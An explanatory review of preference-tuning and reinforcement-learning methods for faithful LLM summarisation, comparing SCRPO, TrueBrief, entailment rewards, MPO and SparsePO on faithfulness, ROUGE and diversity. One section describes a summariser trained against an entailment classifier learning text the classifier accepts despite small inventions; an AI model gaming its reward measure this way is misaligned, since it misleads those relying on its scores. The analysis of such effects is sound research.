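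**Self Critique and Refinement-based Preference Optimization (SCRPO)** has a model correct its own work. In *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025) prompted the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to write several summaries of a document. The same model listed the facts in each summary, checked whether the document entailed them, and rewrote the summary to fix those that failed. The share of failed facts is the summary's hallucination score. S1 contains two facts, that the flatmate left the cat and that the flatmate has paid for its food. One of them fails, so S1 should score 0.5. Among the summaries with errors, the researchers used the one with the highest score as the rejected example and the rewritten version of the one with the lowest score as the preferred example.

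*TrueBrief* adds errors to reference summaries. A program finds names and other entities, and a language model replaces them with false ones, then paraphrases some sentences to add unsupported information. "Dana left her cat with me" might become "Laura left her cat with me after losing her job." DPO then trains the summariser to prefer the original. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, false entities plus light paraphrasing gave a faithfulness score of 0.77. With heavy paraphrasing instead, the score fell to 0.71, below the 0.73 reported without any injected errors.

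Roit and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability, according to a classifier, that the document entails the summary. A weight α divides the objective between this reward and staying close to the supervised model. Dividing the objective by 1 − α gives the usual KL-penalised form with β = α/(1 − α), and the best solution is then:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;P(\text{entailment}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

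They tried α = 0.1 and α = 0.2, which make the exponent 9 and 4. Suppose the supervised model is equally likely to write two summaries, and the classifier gives them entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The ideal tuned model would write the higher-scoring one about 198 times as often as the other with α = 0.1, and about 10 times as often with α = 0.2. A small change in α can therefore greatly change how much the classifier's scores affect the output.

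### Which methods lost similarity to the reference

The table gives typical results from each method. The faithfulness scores come from different measures, so only changes within a row are comparable:

| Method, dataset and model | Faithfulness before | After | Relevance measure before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.2 | 91.6 | ROUGE-L 26.7 | 26.1 |
| MPO, XSum, Mistral-7B | 66.3 | 68.6 | ROUGE-L 30.7 | 31.1 |
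| Two agreeing measures, TL;DR, GPT-J | 89.6 | 93.8 | ROUGE-L 26.8 | 22.3 |
| Two agreeing measures, XSum, BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | ROUGE-L 36.4 | 33.9 |
| SCRPO, XSum, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 0.76 | Judged relevance 4.18 | 4.23 |
| TrueBrief, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.77 | ROUGE-L 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Entailment reward, XSum, α = 0.1 | 63.9 | 94.7 | ROUGE-L 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Entailment reward, XSum, α = 0.2 | 63.9 | 83.2 | ROUGE-L 37.6 | 37.3 |
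| Entailment reward, TL;DR, α = 0.1 | 94.1 | 99.4 | ROUGE-L 29.1 | 29.1 |

Faithfulness rose in every row. ROUGE fell most consistently with the method of Ye and colleagues. They tested four models on both TL;DR and XSum, and in all eight cases AlignScore rose and ROUGE-L fell by 0.5 to 4.5 points. When ChatGPT compared the tuned models' summaries with those of the untuned models, it preferred the untuned ones in seven of the eight cases. The reasons it gave were mostly that the tuned summaries left out details, apparently to avoid errors. Language models used as judges may favour longer text, but an editor might well want some of those details too.

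After MPO, summaries stayed nearly as similar to the reference as before, with ROUGE-L changing by between −0.6 and +0.5 points across seven combinations of model and dataset. AlignScore gains were also modest, between 0.4 and 4.6 points, so ROUGE-L may have changed little partly because MPO changed the summaries less.

The other teams had less success with MPO. Hu and colleagues found that it made Qwen2.5 slightly less faithful on both news datasets, as measured by MiniCheck. They skipped the supervised fine-tuning that normally precedes MPO to avoid using human-written summaries. Ye and colleagues found that MPO lowered AlignScore in four of their eight cases, but they used the similar pairs from their own method, which Choi and colleagues had already found unsuitable for MPO. For BART on XSum, a fairer comparison is with the 66.4 that Choi and colleagues published. The method of Ye and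 colleagues still scored far higher, at 86.6.

On XSum, the version of the entailment reward with the looser KL constraint gained about 31 points in entailment and lost almost 3 points of ROUGE-L, while the tighter version gained about 19 points and lost hardly any ROUGE-L. The versions also sampled at different temperatures, so the KL weight may not be the only cause. On TL;DR, even the looser version lost no ROUGE-L, because the supervised model already scored 94% on entailment and could be corrected with little drift.

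In *TrueBrief*, ROUGE and faithfulness rose together. However, the preferred summaries in its pairs were the reference summaries, so any training that makes them more likely should raise ROUGE, which measures similarity to the references. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised ROUGE-L about as much as DPO did, from 0.25 to 0.29 for the smallest model. DPO gave higher faithfulness than supervised fine-tuning only in the small models, with scores of 0.77 against 0.73 at half a billion parameters and 0.86 against 0.84 at 1.5 billion. There was no difference at 3 or 7 billion.

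Hu and colleagues had a language model rate coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance instead of using ROUGE. Relevance rose slightly on XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum, a set of chat conversations, but the gains were only 0.02 to 0.06 on a five-point scale and are best read as no loss. Six annotators also compared 80 pairs of XSum summaries. For faithfulness, they preferred the tuned model in 24% of cases and the original in 1%, with ties in the other 75%. For general quality, which the instructions described as covering the most important points without irrelevant detail, they preferred the tuned model in 31% and the original in 28%. The method needed a capable model, because versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters became much less faithful after training on their own corrections.

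### Training and testing with the same measure

A summariser trained with a classifier as its reward will learn to produce text that the classifier accepts, including text with errors that the classifier misses. Roit and colleagues used one entailment classifier both as the reward and as the main test. With α = 0.1, the classifier accepted 94.7% of the XSum summaries, while human raters, who had to answer "no" if any detail lacked support, accepted 56.6%.

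Faithfulness had still improved. The same raters had accepted only 27.3% of the supervised model's summaries, and a question-answering measure not used in training rose from 41 to 55. But the classifier's figure greatly overstates how faithful the summaries had become. The researchers examined 39 summaries that most raters had rejected, and 28 of them contained a small invention, such as a name, a number or a job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without saying what he did, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. He had in fact been an ambassador, but the article did not say so. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries, perhaps because it had learned such facts in its own training, and optimising against it could not remove errors it missed.

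The other methods vary in how well they avoid this problem:

- MPO uses no measure to choose its pairs, so its AlignScore results are a fair test.
- SCRPO relies on Qwen2.5's own judgement for training and on MiniCheck, a separate detector, for testing.
- Ye and colleagues train with SummaC and test with AlignScore. These are different models, but both look for entailment in pieces of the document, so they may share blind spots.
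- *TrueBrief* trains for ten passes over the data and keeps the version with the best faithfulness score on a validation set. It then reports the same kind of score on the test set. This is a milder problem than training on the score, but it still favours whatever that score happens to reward.

The same caution applies to relevance. In *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a conversation summariser with a reward that combined BERTScore (weight 1), ROUGE (0.5), closeness in length to the reference (0.3), and a language model's rating of coverage, inference, faithfulness and conciseness (1). Nearly two-thirds of the weight therefore went to resembling the reference. The paper reports that ROUGE and BERTScore matched those of strong earlier systems while faithfulness improved. Because both scores were part of the reward, this result is weak evidence that training for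 faithfulness does not affect relevance. It does suggest that developers can keep ROUGE high by including it in the reward.

### Why ROUGE can fall when relevance does not

Roit and colleagues also asked their raters whether each summary captured the salient information and whether it was concise. They used 100 XSum articles, with three raters for each summary:

| Summaries | Fully supported | Salient | Concise | ROUGE-L |
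|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised T5 | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 37.6 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 37.3 |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 34.8 |
| Reference summaries | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | – |

Human raters found the summaries from the version with the lowest ROUGE-L the most relevant. The margins of error were about ±5 percentage points, so the difference in salience between that version and the supervised model is too large to attribute to chance. The raters may not have judged salience entirely separately from support, since an invented detail can make a summary seem to miss the point. Even so, these results give no reason to think that relevance fell with ROUGE.

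The references cause part of the fall. Raters found that fewer than a quarter of them were fully supported by their articles, so a summariser that stops guessing at unsupported details will match them less closely. In the earlier example about Dana's job, tuning that removed the lucky guess would lower ROUGE-L from 0.86 to 0.76, even though the developer wanted that change.

Shorter output is another cause. With α = 0.1, the average XSum summary shrank from 21.7 words to 17.7. To see what the summariser was dropping, Roit and colleagues followed individual summaries through training with α = 0.2 and examined 60 whose classifier label had changed, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had removed a detail. For example, it dropped the words "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a summary about police arresting two people after a boy died at a water park. In 13, it had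 replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. In 16, it had changed the main claim. Some summaries fell into more than one group.

These omissions may actually reduce relevance. If S4 loses its second half and becomes "My flatmate left her cat with me", the post still entails it, and ROUGE-L falls from 1 to 0.67. The lower score is deserved here because the unpaid food was part of the poster's point. But neither entailment nor ROUGE measures whether a missing detail was important. The smallest T5 model in the entailment-reward experiments was an extreme case of omission. Under the settings that worked for the larger models, it produced summaries half as long as the references.

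Copying can also lower ROUGE, particularly on XSum, whose references reword their articles heavily. With α = 0.1, the share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%. The copied passages remained short, averaging about one word by the researchers' measure, so the summariser used more of the article's vocabulary without copying whole phrases. Choi and colleagues also repeated MPO, using each round's beam-search summaries as the preferred examples for the next. Over three rounds, the summaries became more faithful and took more of their text from the post. In one example, the third-round summary was close to the post's title.

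### Comparing summarisers that copy equally

In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2022), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a gain in faithfulness comes only from extra copying. They fine-tuned ordinary summarisers on parts of a dataset whose reference summaries copy to different degrees. Plotting each summariser's faithfulness against how much it copies gives a curve showing how faithful a model becomes through copying alone. A new method counts as an improvement only if it lies above the curve. Several methods that had been reported to improve faithfulness did not consistently meet this standard.

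Suppose untuned summarisers that take 70% of their words from the document are faithful 60% of the time, and those that take 80% are faithful 70% of the time. If tuning moves a model from 70% copying and 60% faithfulness to 80% copying and 72% faithfulness, its faithfulness rises by 12 points, but it is only two points more faithful than an untuned summariser that copies as much.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues traced similar curves a year later in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They adjusted the decoding of one model to make it reword more or less, instead of training several models, and had people judge the results. Summaries generally became less factual as rewording increased, but the rate depended on factors such as the training data. A curve from one dataset therefore can't be used as the standard for another.

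No published work compares any of the five methods with a full curve of this kind, but some of their results come close. Roit and colleagues compared their smallest model with two earlier systems designed for faithfulness, CLIFF and FactPegasus. Both copied longer passages than the tuned model did, yet the classifier accepted only 68% of CLIFF's summaries and 62% of FactPegasus's, against 80% of the tuned model's. The classifier had also supplied the reward, so the human ratings are more convincing. Raters found 38% of the summaries from a more tightly constrained version of the small model fully supported, against 28% for CLIFF, an advantage that copying doesn't explain.

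The larger model of Stiennon and colleagues also does well on a rough version of the test. Labellers rated it more accurate than the supervised model, although it copied slightly less. About 46% of the two-word sequences in its summaries appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for the supervised model. The smaller tuned model copied more than its supervised counterpart, 53% against 49%, so some of its gain in accuracy could have come from copying.

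This check matters most for the method of Ye and colleagues, because both measures used to label its preference pairs are likely to favour copied sentences. Its largest gain, almost 25 AlignScore points, was for BART on XSum, the dataset where copied sentences differ most in style from the references.

### When faithfulness and relevance improve together

Hu and colleagues found that the choice of pairs can decide whether relevance suffers. In one version of SCRPO, they generated a single summary of each document with beam search, had the model correct it, and used the two as a pair. In the version they adopted, they generated several summaries and paired the worst with the correction of the best. The training method and the model were the same:

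| Dataset and version | MiniCheck | Judged relevance |
|---|---|---|
| XSum, untuned | 0.70 | 4.18 |
| XSum, one summary and its correction | 0.83 | 3.97 |
| XSum, best correction and worst summary | 0.76 | 4.23 |
| CNN/DailyMail, untuned | 0.72 | 4.21 |
| CNN/DailyMail, one summary and its correction | 0.88 | 4.03 |
| CNN/DailyMail, best correction and worst summary | 0.81 | 4.23 |

Pairing a summary with its own correction gave the larger gain in faithfulness but lowered relevance. One likely reason is that the simplest way to correct an unsupported fact is to delete it. The two summaries in such a pair would then often differ mainly in what the preferred one leaves out, and DPO would reward omission. When the two summaries started from different drafts, the preferred one would more often have contained other content in place of the error. The researchers did not test this explanation or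 report the length of the summaries.

Work on scientific and clinical text also suggests that the choice of training examples matters. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023), Adams and colleagues trained summarisers on sets of better and worse summaries and varied how they chose the sets. Faithfulness improved most when the worse summaries copied heavily from the source and were ones the model was likely to write. Relevance improved most when the summaries in a set had widely different relevance scores. A set chosen to improve one quality may therefore do little for the other, or harm it, but this doesn't mean the two are incompatible.

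Developers can also label preference pairs for both relevance and faithfulness. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), Ri, Deas and McKeown ranked candidate summaries of one political side's views by how well they covered that side's main points and how faithful they were. Tuning on preference pairs made from these rankings improved both coverage and faithfulness. They measured coverage against the key points of the source texts, so a summary could score higher without imitating a reference summary.

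## What the SparsePO summarisation experiment shows

SparsePO trains on ordinary preference pairs but changes how much each token counts. When Christopoulou and colleagues tested it on Reddit posts in 2024, its summaries were closer to the posters' own than those of rival methods with about the same lexical diversity, but its EDNA was lower. These scores don't establish that SparsePO gains relevance by giving up faithfulness, because EDNA also falls when a model's summaries agree with one another more. The researchers also used a different β for SparsePO than for its rivals.

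### A weight for each token

DPO sums the changes in probability over all the tokens of a summary, with equal weight for each token. But a preference can depend on very few words, such as "not" and "now" in the cat summaries. When Christopoulou and colleagues trained a model with DPO to write positive film reviews, some of the largest changes were on opinion words such as "pretty" and "weak", but others were on scattered single words. They therefore gave each token its own weight.

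They started from the objective of token-level DPO (TDPO), a variant by Yongcheng Zeng and colleagues. At each position, the model gains by choosing a token that leads to a better summary. It also pays a penalty of β times the KL divergence between its own next-token probabilities and the reference model's. Christopoulou and colleagues multiply this penalty by a weight *m_t*, so the local penalty is β*m_t*. The best next-token probabilities are then:

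$$\pi^{*}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{1}{Z(x,y_{<t})}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta\, m_t}\,Q(x,y_{<t},y_t)\Big)$$

Here *y_t* is the next token and *y*₍<*t*₎ are the tokens before it. *Q* is the expected total reward if the model chooses that token and the reference model generates the rest. The formula has the same form as the optimum for whole summaries, with β*m_t* in place of β. Where the weight *m_t* is low, the same difference in *Q* moves the model further from the reference model.

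Suppose the model has written "My flatmate left her cat with me and has", and the reference model gives "not" a probability of 60% and "now" 40%. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 0.1 in *Q* between the two words, the formula gives these probabilities for "not", the true word:

| Weight | Local penalty | "Not", if *Q* is higher for "not" | "Not", if *Q* is higher for "now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 36% |
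| 0.5 | 0.05 | 92% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 99.6% | 1% |

A low weight helps where the learned preferences are right but does more damage where they are wrong. The weight can't favour either of the two words, because in the derivation it depends only on the post and the tokens already written.

During training, the weight multiplies a token's reward as well as its KL term. Each summary gets a score:

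$$s(y)=\beta\sum_{t} m_t\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}-K_t\right]$$

*K_t* is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at position *t*. As in DPO, the loss is −log σ of the preferred summary's score minus the rejected one's. A token with a weight of zero drops out of the loss, so training neither rewards a change there nor penalises drift. The formula for the optimum doesn't cover that case because it would require dividing by zero.

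One step of the derivation is doubtful. It requires an average over the tokens the reference model would write, but the final formula uses the tuned model's tokens instead, which reverses both the sign and the direction of the KL term. The optimum doesn't depend on this step, but it is less certain that minimising the loss leads to that optimum.

### Where the weights come from

SparsePO learns its token weights using extra layers trained together with the summariser. For each layer of the reference model, a small trainable layer turns a token's internal representation into one number, and a final layer combines these numbers into a weight. Both steps replace negative results with zero, so some weights are exactly zero, which is why the method is called sparse.

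MaPO, which is unrelated to Choi and colleagues' MPO, has nothing extra to train. It averages the reference model's activations (the numbers its internal units output) at each token, then standardises these averages across the summary, so tokens with unusually high activations get high weights. The derivation requires weights between 0 and 1, but standardised values average zero, so some must be negative. Christopoulou and colleagues describe no step that corrects this.

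Neither variant uses the weights after training, so the finished summariser runs like any other.

Another experiment, on a 410-million-parameter model trained with general preference data, gives some idea of how much the choice of tokens matters. The average score on a set of reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks was 8.14 with learned weights, 7.51 with random weights, and 7.01 with learned weights that could only be 0 or 1. Learning the weights helped, but random ones came fairly close, so part of any advantage might come from loosening the penalty on some tokens, whether or not they are the right ones. The researchers did not repeat this test on summaries. For summarisation, they got the best results with only 20% to 40% of the weights at zero, which suggests that a preference between summaries depends on more than a few words.

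### The test on Reddit posts

All the systems started from the same 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR. To save memory, Christopoulou and colleagues used QLoRA, which stores the original model at low precision and trains only a small set of added parameters.

The SparsePO experiment used 40,000 preference pairs for training, drawn from the data that Stiennon and colleagues released. Half were direct comparisons. The other half came from summaries that labellers had rated one at a time, with the highest-rated treated as preferred and the lowest-rated as rejected. One pass through the data in batches of 256 makes about 156 updates, which is a short training run.

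The researchers compared SparsePO and MaPO with DPO and two versions of TDPO. Each system wrote five summaries of each of 120 test posts at each of four temperatures (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0), for a total of 2,400 summaries per system. They measured relevance with ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and lexical diversity with Self-BLEU. They did not say which variant of SummaC they used for EDNA.

SparsePO had higher ROUGE-L and BERTScore than the rival methods at comparable Self-BLEU, and lower EDNA. The gaps on every measure narrowed as the temperature rose, and at 1.0 all the systems scored about the same. The researchers plot the scores but do not state the size of any gap.

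The narrowing may occur because low temperatures magnify small differences between models. If one model gives "not" a 55% chance and "now" 45%, and another gives each 50%, a temperature of 0.25 raises the 55% to 69% and leaves the 50% unchanged. The systems may therefore have learned nearly the same thing. The gaps at low temperature still matter, because someone who wants one good summary will usually choose a low temperature.

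### Comparing summarisers at the same diversity

Christopoulou and colleagues conclude that SparsePO achieves a better trade-off between relevance and diversity. One way to make this precise is to compare systems by dominance, where one system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The results that no other result dominates form the frontier, along which any gain on one measure comes with a loss on another. A new method improves the trade-off if its results lie beyond the old frontier, not just at a different point along it.

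This is why comparing systems at a single temperature can mislead. Suppose summariser B is a copy of summariser A that is more confident, so that its probabilities at any temperature are those of A at half that temperature. With invented scores:

| Temperature | A: ROUGE-L | A: Self-BLEU | B: ROUGE-L | B: Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27 | 0.60 | 28 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 0.40 | 27 | 0.60 |
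| 1.0 | 22 | 0.15 | 26 | 0.40 |

At a temperature of 1.0, B scores four ROUGE-L points higher than A, but a developer could get the same result from A by lowering its temperature. Both score 26 at a Self-BLEU of 0.40, so a better method would have to score more than 26 at that same Self-BLEU.

Two systems sampled at four temperatures rarely have exactly the same Self-BLEU, so comparing their relevance at equal Self-BLEU requires interpolation. Since A scores 26 for relevance at a Self-BLEU of 0.40 and 27 at 0.60, it should score about 26.5 at 0.50, and a rival that scored 27.2 at 0.50 would be 0.7 points ahead. Christopoulou and colleagues rightly compare relevance at similar levels of Self-BLEU, but they don't describe any interpolation.

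It is less clear that the SparsePO paper compared EDNA in the same way. At any one temperature, system B's summaries repeat each other more than system A's, so B's EDNA will probably be lower even if both systems have learned the same thing. A lower EDNA is informative only if it persists when the two systems' wording is equally varied.

SparsePO may dominate DPO on ROUGE-L and Self-BLEU, but if its EDNA is lower, it does not dominate DPO once EDNA is included. Both could then be on the frontier, and the choice would depend on how much a developer cares about whatever lowered EDNA.

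The film-review experiment compared the methods more fully than the summarisation experiment, which varied the temperature but used only one β for each method. For film reviews, the researchers trained each method with 17 values of β from 0.01 to 20. Every 100 training steps, they recorded how positive its reviews were and how far it had drifted from the reference model. MaPO had the best results at moderate drift. SparsePO's results were spread over a much wider range, and more of them were at high drift than for any other method.

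### From similarity to relevance

The higher ROUGE-L and BERTScore show that SparsePO's summaries were closer to the posters' own. But both scores would rise even if SparsePO had only learned to pick the same points as the posters, or to guess details that posters tend to leave out of their posts.

All the systems were scored against the same 120 references, so a poor reference affected every system. This makes the comparison less sensitive to random flaws, such as a reference that happens to leave out the landlord's deadline, but not to habits that posters share, because a model that picks up those habits scores higher on every post.

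Christopoulou and colleagues also treat relevance as the measure of alignment, meaning how well a model has learned the labellers' preferences. Similarity to the posters' summaries is a poor measure of this, because the labellers in the original study usually preferred the larger tuned model's summaries to the posters' own. A model that had learned the labellers' preferences very well could therefore score lower on ROUGE than one that had learned them less well.

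A gain in relevance is still plausible, because labellers gave a lot of weight to coverage, and a summary that covers the post's main point will often resemble the poster's own. People could confirm it by listing the important points of each post and counting how many each summary includes.

### Variety that Self-BLEU can't detect

Systems with the same Self-BLEU are equally varied in wording but not necessarily in content. For example, without smoothing, S2 and S4, which report the same news, have the same Self-BLEU as S2 and S3, which report different news.

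Karouzos and colleagues found that preference tuning made Olmo 3's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles more alike in content but not in wording. If SparsePO had a similar effect, comparing it with DPO at the same Self-BLEU would not reveal the loss of semantic diversity, and the lower EDNA might be the only sign of it.

Christopoulou and colleagues expected the opposite, reasoning that if only the important tokens have to stay close to the reference model, the rest are free to vary. But a lower penalty does not itself reward variety, and it can make the output more uniform if the reward favours one option. In the "not" and "now" example, the reference model gave the two words fairly similar probabilities, and with the lowest weight the tuned model gave almost all the probability to one of them.

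The programming tests also give mixed evidence. Each model generated 100 solutions to every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of them worked, which favours a model that tries different approaches. SparsePO with shared weights solved more problems than DPO on MBPP (64.8% against 62.4%) but fewer on HumanEval (42.7% against 46.3%).

### Why EDNA can fall without a loss of faithfulness

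A lower *E* (entailment by the post) and a higher *S* (Self-Entailment) both reduce EDNA. These invented scores show how three quite different models could all have the same EDNA, below that of a rival:

| Model | *E* | *S* | EDNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.65 |
| Less faithful, equally varied | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.60 |
| Equally faithful, more repetitive | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.60 |
| More faithful, much more repetitive | 0.80 | 0.520 | 0.60 |

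The last model is the most faithful of the four, as its lower EDNA score indicates greater faithfulness.

A gain in relevance could cause the repetition. Suppose each of a model's summaries has a 60% chance of including the poster's main point, independently of the others. Two summaries will then both include it 36% of the time. If training raises the chance to 80%, that figure rises to 64%. *S* and ROUGE-L would both rise, and the summaries might be just as faithful as before.

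There are also reasons to suspect a real loss of faithfulness. SparsePO lets the model drift further from the reference model at some tokens, which makes errors more likely where the learned preferences are wrong. AlignScore also fell after preference tuning in the GPT-J models that Choi and colleagues tested on TL;DR.

A third possibility is that *E* fell because SummaC can score true sentences too low when they combine facts from different parts of the post. If SparsePO's summaries had more of these sentences than DPO's, *E* would fall even if the post supported everything in the summaries.

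Christopoulou and colleagues describe a loss of "entailment-based faithfulness and diversity", which is accurate because it names both parts of the measure. Shortening this to "less faithful" would be a mistake.

They could have separated these explanations by reporting *E* and *S*, which they already needed to calculate EDNA. If *E* was lower and *S* unchanged, the post supported SparsePO's summaries less well, at least according to SummaC. If *E* was unchanged and *S* higher, the summaries were more repetitive. If both changed, the two scores would show by how much. They should report the scores for each temperature, because *S* is close to 1 for any model whose summaries are nearly identical.

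The separate scores would not show whether a fall in *E* came from real errors or from SummaC's trouble with combined facts. Somebody would have to read some of the summaries with low SummaC scores to find out. A higher *S* also would not matter to a reader who needs only one summary.

### Differences other than the method

Christopoulou and colleagues also used a lower β for SparsePO (0.1) than for MaPO, DPO and both versions of TDPO (0.5). In the earlier example of S3 and S4, the same reduction in β raised the probability of S4 from 60% to 88%. The lower β could therefore make SparsePO follow the labellers' preferences more closely, and make its summaries more alike, whether or not the token weights helped.

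The size of this difference is hard to judge, because the actual penalty is β times the weight. If SparsePO's weights stay between 0 and 1, as the derivation requires, its penalty is at most a fifth of DPO's. But SparsePO computes its weights in a way that allows them to exceed 1, and a weight of 5 would raise the penalty to 0.5, the same as DPO's. The researchers used weight decay, which pulls the parameters of the extra layers towards zero, but they did not report the average weight. After only about 156 updates, the models may also have been far from their optimal probabilities, in which case β would have mattered less.

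MaPO and DPO both had a β of 0.5, so comparing them would avoid the problem. But the researchers attribute the better trade-off to SparsePO and do not discuss MaPO's summarisation scores separately. A more direct test would be to train DPO at 0.1 and SparsePO at 0.5, or to use several values for each, as they did for film reviews.

Length could also have affected all the measures. Suppose a poster's summary has 30 words, and the model's summary has 25 words and shares a longest common subsequence of 10 words with it. Its ROUGE-L is 20/55, or 0.36. If the model adds 10 words and four of them extend that subsequence, the score rises to 28/65, or 0.43. A longer summary can also contain more unsupported claims, which could lower *E*. Longer summaries could therefore explain both the higher relevance and the lower EDNA.

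The researchers tried to limit the influence of length by removing training pairs whose summaries differed by more than 100 words. This filter probably removed very little, because the dataset's summaries are so short that two would rarely differ by even 50 words. Reporting the average length of each system's summaries would show whether length remained a problem.

The test set was also small. If the difference in ROUGE-L between two systems varied from post to post with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average over 120 posts would have a margin of error of about ±1.4 points. Drawing five summaries of each post reduces the noise from sampling but not the variation between posts. Christopoulou and colleagues tested the differences with bootstrap resampling, which recalculates them many times on random selections of the test data, but they don't state in their discussion of the results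 which differences were statistically significant. Resampling also can't show how much the scores would change if the same model were retrained with a different random seed.

### The version published in 2025

Christopoulou and colleagues posted the preprint on 7 October 2024 and a revised version with a rewritten abstract on 31 October 2025. The paper appeared in November 2025 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

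In the published abstract, Christopoulou and colleagues report that win rate for summarisation rose by 10 percentage points with no loss of relevance or faithfulness. The 2024 abstract had emphasised reasoning tasks and did not mention faithfulness. In 2024 SparsePO's summaries were closer to the references than those of its rivals, but in the published abstract they claim only that relevance did not suffer.

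A win rate is closer than ROUGE to what preference tuning aims for. The meaning of SparsePO's 10-point lead over DPO depends on how the summaries were compared. If each method's summaries were compared with the posters' summaries, SparsePO might have won 60% of the time and DPO 50%. If they were compared with each other, the lead could mean 55% against 45%. The abstract doesn't specify the comparison or the judge. The judge matters because people and language models have different biases.

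The reason the findings on faithfulness changed is unknown. The researchers may have trained the models with different settings or measured faithfulness in another way. They could also have found no loss with the same models by testing only at a temperature of 1.0, where every system had about the same EDNA in 2024.

The two versions may both be correct. If EDNA fell in 2024 because SparsePO's summaries had become more repetitive, a measure of faithfulness alone would not have fallen. The published abstract makes no claim about diversity, so a developer who needs several different summaries of the same post can't assume from it that any repetition has gone.
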